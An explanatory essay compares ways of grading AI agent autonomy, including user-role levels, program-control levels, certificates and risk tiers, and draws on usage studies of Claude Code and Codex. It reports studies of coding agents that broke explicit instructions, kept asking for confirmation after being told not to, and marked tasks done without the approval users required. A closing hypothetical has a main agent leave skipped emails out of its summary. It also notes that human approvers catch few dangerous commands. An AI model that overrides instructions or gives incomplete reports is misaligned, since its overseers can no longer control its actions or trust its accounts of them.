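During a task, Claude Code edits files, runs code and directs other agents by itself. It is therefore a Level 2 consultant on the DeepMind table if judged by who starts the work, but close to a Level 4 expert if judged by who leads it. Both ratings are defensible, so a salesperson and a safety officer could each choose the one that suited them.

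## What changes when AI agents are graded by the user's role?

On the DeepMind table, Claude Code's level depends on whether you consider who starts the work or who leads it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead grade agents by what the user has to do once the work has begun. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

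The user is whoever makes the original request, and that can be another program. If a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent then asks the chatbot for more details, that doesn't make it the chatbot's user.

### One request, five designs

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so they vary only the agent's autonomy in their running example. The agent's model can operate a computer through its screen, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

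| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | What the user can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1:** operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request, completes lines of code | Plan and run the whole study | Leave the planning to the agent |
| **L2:** collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on its share of the tasks | Rewrite the plan, keep some tasks, edit the agent's work, take over at any time | Count on the agent being free when needed |
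| **L3:** consultant | Plans and carries out the study, asking for advice along the way | Comment, request changes, pause the agent | Take over the agent's work |
| **L4:** approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval | Choose in advance which actions need approval, supply passwords, accept or reject proposals | Help to shape the plan |
| **L5:** observer | Does the whole study and writes the report | Read the activity log, switch the agent off | Change anything else |

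When an agent can't open an article, its behaviour depends on its level. An L2 agent reports the problem, and the user lets it skip the article. An L4 agent asks for a password and skips the article if it doesn't get one. An L5 agent has nobody to ask, so it keeps trying or finds a way to do without the article.

L3 and L4 are the hardest to tell apart, because both agents plan the work and both sometimes contact the user. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report. An L4 agent might instead choose a casual document with bullet points and ask only for confirmation, offering other formats if the user refuses. The user of an L3 agent, called a consultant, can therefore suggest something the agent hasn't thought of, while the user of an L4 agent, called an approver, mostly judges what the agent proposes.

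Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and for people who are learning a skill. They consider L4 suitable for jobs with many small decisions, where a mistake does little harm. They are more doubtful about L5 because small errors can build up over many steps. L5 may be justified if the agent works in a sealed environment, or if the material is so complicated that a person's help would make the result worse.

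They also worry that approvers will stop paying attention and agree to everything. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that an approval step may not be enough to make people careful.

The names of the roles can mislead. OpenAI sold an agent called Operator, which is also the name of a user role in the scale, but Feng and colleagues place that agent at L2, where the user is a collaborator. The ratings of example products in the Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* date from June 2025, and a later version of a product might belong at another level.

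### The unsupervised calculator

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, so it can apply to software. In practice, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools.

Their test case is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background of an application and does large numbers of calculations unsupervised. It therefore has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

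A developer who is worried about an agent can therefore remove some of its tools or make it consult the user more often. The calculator agent shows that removing tools doesn't have to reduce autonomy. But low agency doesn't guarantee safety, because the harm depends on what happens to the results, so the agent's environment needs to be described too. For example, if a payroll system pays out whatever the calculator agent computes, one wrong total could be expensive.

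An agent's capability also doesn't determine its level of autonomy. A developer can make an excellent agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one work unsupervised on simple tasks. Morris and colleagues had already argued this, and the running example goes further by using the same model at all five levels.

But developers can't make every model work well at every level. An L3 agent has to identify what its user can usefully advise on and when to ask, and an L4 agent has to identify which actions are serious enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems for developers. A model that can't detect when it needs help may be safer at L1, where the user makes the plan, or on a task as simple as the calculator's.

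### Certificates and how to test for them

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

The developer would give the issuer a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help them build teams of agents, since a team of only L1 agents would wait for someone to assign the work, while L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody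 could steer them.

Certificates could also improve safety tests that measure only whether an agent can finish a dangerous task alone. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money by itself, while an L4 agent fails the same test because it needs one approval. The L4 agent would look much safer, even though it could also earn money if its user clicked once to approve.

Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. Companies update agents often, so renewals could be frequent. *Soei* (2026) proposes a more continuous arrangement, in which a coding agent would get a level for one class of task when its recorded results met a target, and would lose it automatically if, for example, a new model made those results worse. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring more test scenarios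 and a higher pass mark for higher levels.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is L5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who only gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

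This procedure detects some design choices. A capable agent that refuses to act without approval will fail the first round, so it can't be L5. But the level still depends on capability. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and an agent scores 70% alone, 76% with approvals and 88% with advice, which makes it L3. If the developer installs a better model that scores 82% alone, the agent becomes L5, even if its rules about when to consult the user haven't changed.

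An L3 certificate is supposed to assure people that the agent will stop and consult them, but the test shows only that the agent needs advice to succeed. Without that advice, the agent might carry on and fail. An issuer would also have to count how often the agent acted when it should have waited.

### Two meanings of "consultant"

In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues put "consultant" before "collaborator" because they name the AI's role, which grows from giving advice to sharing the work. Feng and colleagues reverse the order because they name the user's role, which shrinks as the AI's grows.

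These are the closest matches, though none is exact:

| AI's role in Levels of AGI | User's role in Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|
| **1:** tool | **L1:** operator |
| **2:** consultant | **L1:** operator |
| **3:** collaborator | **L2:** collaborator |
| **4:** expert | **L3:** consultant |
| **5:** agent | **L4:** approver, or **L5:** observer |

If a company's policy allows AI "at consultant level", one manager might think the AI may only advise staff, while another might think it may do the job and ask staff for advice. The company would need to specify in the policy whether the consultant is the AI or the staff member.

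At the top level of their scale, Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous agent to know when to consult people, but an L5 agent on the user-role scale has no way to consult anyone. An assistant that runs someone's finances and consults them only before very large payments could therefore be at the top of Morris and colleagues' scale but at L4 on the user-role scale.

The user-role scale resolves the difficulty with Claude Code. By definition, the user makes the first request at every level, so who starts the work no longer affects the rating. If a coding agent works for six hours after that request, its level depends on what the user does during that time. The agent is probably L3 if it asks for advice on the design, and L4 if it asks only for a password and permission to publish.

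### Who controls the program?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade how much control passes from the developer and the user to the model. At the complaints desk, their five levels might look like this:

1. **Simple processor:** the program displays the model's summary of a complaint.
2. **Router:** the model decides whether the complaint goes to refunds or repairs.
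3. **Tool call:** the model chooses the refund function and fills in the amount.
4. **Multi-step agent:** the model keeps choosing the next step and decides when to stop.
5. **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes a new program to deal with the complaint and runs it.

This scale shows what developers can still prevent. At the first four levels, they control the code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. But a model that writes and runs its own code might cause a security breach that no developer foresaw.

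Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as control passes to the model, and they find no clear benefit in giving it full control. They base this on a review of research, products and marketing, in which they considered values such as safety, privacy and accuracy one at a time. They did not measure how much harm agents cause at each level.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The incident is a good reason to let people check a machine's conclusions before anyone acts on them. It is weaker evidence about code-writing in particular, because those computers made a dangerous error without having to write a program.

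### Profiles, source code and authority

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel doubt that one number is enough to describe an AI system. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they score a system from 0 to 5 on each of four properties: autonomy (its ability to act without outside direction), efficacy (its power to change its surroundings), goal complexity (how complicated a goal it can pursue), and generality (the range of tasks it can handle).

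| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can affect only a board game, while Claude can send commands to other software. The efficacy score accounts for this difference by combining the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment it acts in. An agent with a limited effect scores 1 if it acts in a simulation, 2 if it can influence the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects.

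Those three kinds of environment leave out an important case, an agent that orders a bank transfer by sending a command to the bank's computer. Such an agent isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to act for it, and doesn't touch a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their scoring initial guidance and suggest that it might also account for whether people can reverse an action.

The autonomy score in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is also difficult to translate into a user's role. The index documents 30 deployed agents and treats a score of 3 as equivalent to L2, the collaborator level. But a system with that score does most tasks independently and relies on a person only for critical decisions, which sounds closer to L3 or L4.

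Other researchers look inside the agent's software. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read the code that connects a model to its tools, so they can assess an agent without running it and risking any harm. They score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- the actions the agent can take
- the environment it can reach
- how freely its parts can interact
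- how often it consults a person
- how easily people can see what it is doing

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight received the highest score for actions because they could run any code, and seven never consulted the user. GPT-Academic had the highest scores for actions, environment and interaction but always consulted the user, a combination that a single average would have hidden.

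The researchers' scores agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about the agent's possible actions (0.30) than about how often it consulted people (0.65), because developers can add their own tools, which makes the code harder to judge.

Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether an agent that asks after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks after trying several searches. Feng and colleagues add the related criticism that code alone doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact.

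*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) grades agents by what they have the authority to do. It distinguishes authority to carry out a task, to divide it into smaller ones, to start new tasks, and to change how the team works together. Agents at the first two of its five levels, AL0 and AL1, have none of this authority, though an AL1 agent can make suggestions. AL2 agents may carry out tasks, AL3 agents may also divide tasks and start new ones, and AL4 agents may also change how the team works together.

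This approach shows how an agent's authority can change within a single project. In one example, several agents help write and rank software requirements. The agents playing the developer and the tester are at AL1 while they comment on someone else's draft, but move to AL2 when they produce their own rankings.

The levels still combine some kinds of authority that a manager may want to grant separately. A manager might let an agent divide its assigned work into steps but forbid it to start anything new, and no level describes that arrangement. Hasan and colleagues present their model as a vision for future methods. They illustrate it with one tool but don't test whether it helps people run a project.

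### The same agent at the bottom and the top

Suppose an analyst at the complaints desk uses a coding agent to make charts. The analyst decides which chart to make, and the agent writes a short program and runs it only after the analyst approves it. The company also has a calculator agent. Every night it adds up the refunds owed, and its user can only read a log and switch the agent off.

| Scale | Coding agent | Calculator agent |
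|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: the user's role | **L1:** operator | **L5:** observer |
| Mitchell and colleagues: control of the program | **Fifth of five:** writes and runs new code | **Third of five:** chooses how to use a tool |

The two scales rank the pair in opposite orders, with the coding agent at the bottom of one and the top of the other. The coding agent's ranking depends on which of Mitchell and colleagues' descriptions of full autonomy one uses. In their table, the model only has to create and run new code, but elsewhere they define full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", and the analyst's approval might count as a constraint.

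The disagreement is useful because the user-role scale shows whether anyone has a chance to stop a bad action before it happens, while the program-control scale shows how wide a range of bad actions the agent could take. If the analyst can't read code, their approval offers little protection, and the program-control scale may be the better guide to the danger.

### Levels inside a risk score

Companies have begun to use levels like these in their own rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts the user-role levels for a tool that helps organisations decide how strictly to govern the agents they build. The framework comes from the Responsible AI Institute and isn't a law.

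The assessor chooses a level from L1 to L5. L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve other dimensions, including how sensitive its data is, how many systems it can reach and whether people can undo its actions. The agent goes into Tier 3, the strictest, if it is at L5 or scores 3 on any dimension. Otherwise, a single 2 puts it in Tier 2, and it can be in Tier 1 only if it scores 1 on every dimension. Tier 3 controls include third-party validation, and the agent may need board approval.

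Liu and colleagues designed these rules so that averaging couldn't hide a single serious risk. Their sample decision-support system is only at L1 or L2, with a modest average score of 1.42, but it goes into Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. This is sensible, since an agent can leak medical records while its user remains fully in charge.

The user-role level hardly affects an agent's tier, because autonomy is also one of the twelve dimensions. An L5 agent would normally score 3 on that dimension, which already puts it in Tier 3. An L3 or L4 agent would normally score at least 2, which rules out Tier 1. If Liu and colleagues removed the L1 to L5 rating, each of their seven sample agents would stay in its current tier.

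The other scores can matter much more. The sample agent for purchases and payments scores 1 for its authority to act, a score meant for systems that only read or advise. Under the scoring guide, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would move the payment agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues accept that assessors may reach different results, and this example suggests that two assessors could agree about the user's role and still disagree about the tier.

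In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed another framework for use at ExxonMobil. They like the clarity of the user-role levels but complain that there is no procedure for choosing one. Their framework gives an agent a capability level from C1 to C5, which sets the ceiling for its allowed level, from A1 to A5. Reviewers then look for an allowed level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, the company shouldn't deploy the agent in its current form.

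At A3, agents carry out several steps under supervision. A person must approve each action unless the company can reverse it or limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues note that a company can usually undo a coding agent's changes to a shared code repository, but not an agent's commands to a chemical plant. The company would therefore have good reason to allow the two agents different levels, even if their users had the same role.

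Under the ceiling, a system that can do little more than return a result when called may not go above A1, so a basic program that does sums unsupervised would break the rule, however safe it was. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with the ceiling.

### Is the user's role a single dimension?

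The user-role scale runs in one line from operator to observer. Feng and colleagues would probably say that it measures only one property, in response to the old complaint that a single number can't describe how people and machines share work. Agency, capability and environment need separate descriptions, and an autonomy certificate would specify the agent's tools and surroundings as well as its level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also interprets their proposal as treating autonomy and agency as independent dimensions.

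That is a good answer to the objection that the level doesn't show how much damage an agent could do. It works less well for involvement itself, which Feng and colleagues call "multifaceted". As the levels rise, several things change together: who makes the plan, whether the user can edit the work or take over, and what makes the agent stop and ask. A developer can easily combine these in other ways. For example, a coding agent might make its own plan and never ask for advice, which resembles L4, but let the user edit any file or take over at any moment, which resembles L2.

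Users approve actions near both ends of the scale. An L1 agent that suggests an action waits for the user to approve it, and an L4 agent waits before actions the user has marked as needing approval. An L4 user who marks every action will approve as often as an L1 user but still have no part in the planning. Both that L4 user and one who approves a single payment a month are called "approvers".

The scale also doesn't account for whether an agent's actions can be undone. An L5 agent that reorganises files might keep a complete copy of the originals, while an L2 agent might send emails that nobody can retract. The L2 user has more chances to prevent a mistake, but the L5 user could recover from one more easily once the agent has stopped.

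The five names still have some use. Someone told they are an approver knows roughly when the agent will contact them, which they couldn't learn from "Level 4" alone. A certificate could keep the name and add the details it leaves out. For an agent that manages a shop's orders, it might read "L4: you approve refunds above £100, you can take over at any time, and you can't recall messages to customers".

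## Do people use an AI assistant at one level of autonomy?

Specifying the user's role in a certificate assumes that the role stays the same while the agent works. Coding agents are useful for checking this because many people use them and the software logs each request, action and interruption. Claude Code also lets users switch at any moment between approving each action and letting the agent run without asking, and they can stop it partway through a task.

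Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use these options, using two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, which Anthropic can't join into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude judged things like how complex a task was or whether a person seemed to be involved.

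### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

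A single scale can't show both changes when someone stops approving each action but interrupts more often. Ending the approvals moves them up from Level 5 on the classical scale to Level 7 or beyond, but the extra interruptions mean they take more part in the work, which would move them down.

Anthropic explains the pattern as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

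That is plausible, but the averages don't show that the same people did both. Some experienced users might approve everything automatically and never look, while others approve by hand and interrupt constantly. The heaviest users were also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. They may have been bolder from the start, or had harder tasks that needed more of their input.

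Interruptions are still fairly rare. A typical session has about four turns, according to a later Anthropic study. If each turn had an independent 9% chance of being interrupted, about 31% of four-turn sessions would contain at least one interruption, compared with 19% if the chance were 5%.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that users' trust and ambition probably contributed as well as the models' capability. Length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

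### Did approvers become observers?

A move from approver to observer on the user-role scale would explain only part of what these people did, because an observer can only read the log and switch the agent off. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their cause. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 5% they changed the requirements, acting more like consultants or collaborators. In another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program. The observer role better fits the 17% in which people stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

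A better reply is to grade what the product lets people do instead of what they do. This is closer to what Feng and colleagues intended, since they treat autonomy as a design decision. A Claude Code user can take over at any time, which suggests L2, the collaborator level, even if they never do. But the level is then the same for a user who reads every command and one who has walked away from the computer. That may be acceptable for a certificate, which describes the product, but a manager can't use it to find out whether anyone is checking the work.

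A vendor can also change the assistant's level of autonomy by changing the default setting. Claude Code's original default required users to approve every file change and command, so they couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In this mode, an automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Users who had never chosen a setting therefore no longer had to approve each file change and command.

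Many users had already stopped approving actions themselves. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode is not quite the same, because every action still needs approval, though not from a person. The scales based on what the user approves have no obvious place for this arrangement.

### Who decides what?

The word "approver" can also cover different behavior within one product. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode when it published these figures, along with an experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Still, the difference in rejection rates, 3% for actions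 and 39% for plans, suggests that people judge plans much more critically than single commands.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tried to measure this division of labour directly. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each to the person or to Claude. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

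On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A single combined percentage would hide this difference, and it would also vary with the mix of decisions in a session. At these rates, a person makes nine of the 20 decisions, or 45%, in a session with ten of each kind. In a session with ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the person makes 15 of the 50, or 30%, even though their share of each kind is the same.

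Two numbers are an improvement, but they count every decision equally. The choice of programming language counts as execution, for example, although a company may have to keep using that language for years. It is also hard to say who made a decision when Claude proposes an approach and the user types "fine".

The assistant did more work per instruction when the user had more expertise in the task. It took about five actions after a prompt from a novice and about 12 after a prompt from an expert. Experts gave more precise directions and also got more work done without further involvement, a combination that is hard to place on a scale where one party's share grows as the other's shrinks. The AI model rated expertise partly by how precise the directions were, so the finding doesn't show that expertise alone caused the difference.

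### When the agent stops to ask

The agent can change the level too. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to request passwords or access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

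*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a much lower rate of questions. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and in most kinds of session people interrupted it more often than that. Part of the difference may come from how questions were counted. The paper's example of a question uses a special tool for asking them, so the study may not have counted questions that Claude typed in an ordinary reply. The developers were also early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging software.

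*SWE-chat* does support Anthropic's broader finding that people stay involved. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The rate was similar in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code the user kept. Users seem especially likely to interrupt just before the agent starts changing things. The signal that Claude had finished planning made up 0.1% of all its tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

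Agents sometimes change their level of autonomy against the user's wishes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions where a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the user had told them not to, which gave the user more to do than they wanted. Others marked tasks as done without the approval the user had demanded. The sessions include an early release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The method also misses any problem a developer didn't complain about.

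### Other products and other work

People use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in similarly varied ways. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool in one week of June 2026, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. People therefore sometimes use Codex just to talk and ChatGPT to get things done.

Requests also tend to get smaller during a conversation. The first message to Codex was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take an experienced person over an hour. People tend to hand over a large job and then ask for smaller corrections, so a label based on the first request would overstate how much they delegate later.

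There is much less evidence from outside coding. Software made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample from customers' agents. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to be working. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2, while watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5. Anthropic's models evidently work with very different amounts of supervision in different jobs. But Anthropic saw each action in isolation, so it couldn't tell whether supervision changed during a job. Some of the actions may also have been simulations.

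A single level fits some sessions well. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions in which agents on the software site GitHub worked in the cloud, nearly all of them run by GitHub's own Copilot agent. In each session, the agent works on a task in a fresh, isolated environment and submits its changes as a proposal that people can review. "Works alone, then submits for review" fairly describes one such session. However, the sessions cover 363,624 tasks, an average of 1.75 sessions per task. Anyone grading the whole task also has to include whatever people did between sessions.

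### Thirty-four minutes at the complaints desk

Suppose an analyst at the complaints desk wants a coding agent to find refunds the company paid twice. The session below is invented, but every kind of change in it appears in the usage studies or in Claude Code's settings.

| Minutes | What happens | Closest user role | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0–6** | The analyst asks for a plan and says to change nothing yet. The plan matches customers' names, so the analyst rewrites it to match order numbers | Collaborator | User's wording |
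| **6–11** | The agent starts work, and the analyst approves nine commands in a row | Approver | Permission setting |
| **11–19** | The analyst switches to auto mode and answers some email | Observer | Permission setting |
| **19–21** | The agent asks whether two part-refunds on one order count as a duplicate, and the analyst says only if they are for the same item | Consultant | Agent's choice to ask |
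| **21–27** | The analyst adds "use your judgement from here", and the agent carries on | Observer | User's wording |
| **27–29** | The analyst notices that the agent is using the live database, stops it and gives it last month's copy | Collaborator | User's interruption |
| **29–33** | The analyst tells it to continue, and it finishes the list | Observer | User's wording |
| **33–34** | The agent tries to email the list to an outside accountant. The automated check blocks the message, so the agent asks the analyst, who agrees | Approver | Automated check, then agent's choice to ask |

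The analyst's role changed seven times in 34 minutes. The analyst was an observer for 18 of those minutes, so a grade based on time would be L5. A grade based on the number of exchanges would make the analyst an approver, because ten exchanges were approvals. But the analyst made the most important choices, such as matching order numbers and protecting the live database, during eight minutes as a collaborator. "Observer" is also only approximate, since the analyst could have taken over at any time.

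A grade for this arrangement could apply to the system, the session or each step. A grade for the system can only be a range, because the analyst used four of the five roles without changing products. A grade for the session needs a rule for combining its parts, and weighting them by time, number of exchanges or importance gives different results.

Grading each step separately avoids having to combine the grades, but a typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so it would have about 40 grades. People can also disagree about where a step begins and ends, as with the letter to the landlord. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can write a simple sorting program by itself but can only help someone prepare a lecture on algorithms.

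The right choice depends on who is asking. A company buying the agent needs to know which arrangements the product allows, which is the default, and what can move it from one to another. Someone investigating why the accountant received a customer's details needs to know which arrangement was in place in minute 33. Anthropic concludes that autonomy in use is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", so the investigator would have to examine all three.

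### Runs that continue overnight

Someone is nearby throughout a 34-minute session, but not throughout longer runs. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has their finished proposals ready for review in the morning. Anthropic also reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A person working eight hours a day, every day, would have been at their desk for a third of that time.

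On the classical scale, a Level 5 agent waits for approval, while a Level 6 agent acts unless somebody objects. The difference may hardly matter during the day, because the user answers within a minute. At night, silence is normal and doesn't mean that anyone has considered the question.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. In the afternoon, this brings the user back into the work, but at two in the morning the agent presumably waits, losing six hours if the user returns at eight. A company that finds this delay too long might tell the agent to carry on instead. Choosing a level of autonomy therefore partly means deciding what should happen while everyone is asleep, which a label such as "approver" doesn't show.

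Researchers know least about non-interactive runs. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions excluded them, although Anthropic describes them as a substantial share of activity. The study's figures for how many decisions people make therefore come from the sessions where people were most likely to make them.

### One person, several agents

About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once in the week before 11 June 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues. Inside OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running together at some point. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours in a day, but at the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents running 24 hours a day.

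Anthropic's staff are in a similar position. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee who did nothing but watch could spend only ten minutes on each hour of an agent's work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees have started building tools to monitor the agents. Both companies make the agents they use and give their staff unusually free access to them, so use in other offices may not develop the same way.

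A person can have a different role with each agent. An analyst might write a report with one agent, approve refunds for another, and forget that a third is still checking addresses. An average of these roles wouldn't describe any of them. The roles also affect each other, because attention to one agent leaves less for the others. If the report needs an hour of careful work, the analyst may meanwhile approve refunds without reading them, even though nobody has changed the refund agent's settings. The refund agent's level of autonomy in practice therefore depends on how many other agents the analyst has.

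An agent can also direct other agents. Baumann and colleagues found that in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent gave at least one task to a subagent, a helper that works on part of the job. On the user-role scale, the main agent is then the subagent's user. The analyst might be a collaborator with the main agent and have no direct role with its subagents.

Suppose the main agent sends one subagent to search the refund records and another to search customers' emails. The email subagent can't open some messages, asks the main agent whether to skip them, and gets permission. The main agent then leaves this out of its summary. The analyst may have reviewed the plan carefully and still not know that some emails were never searched. A certificate describing the email subagent as "L4: approver" would be correct, but a reader would probably assume that the approver was a person.
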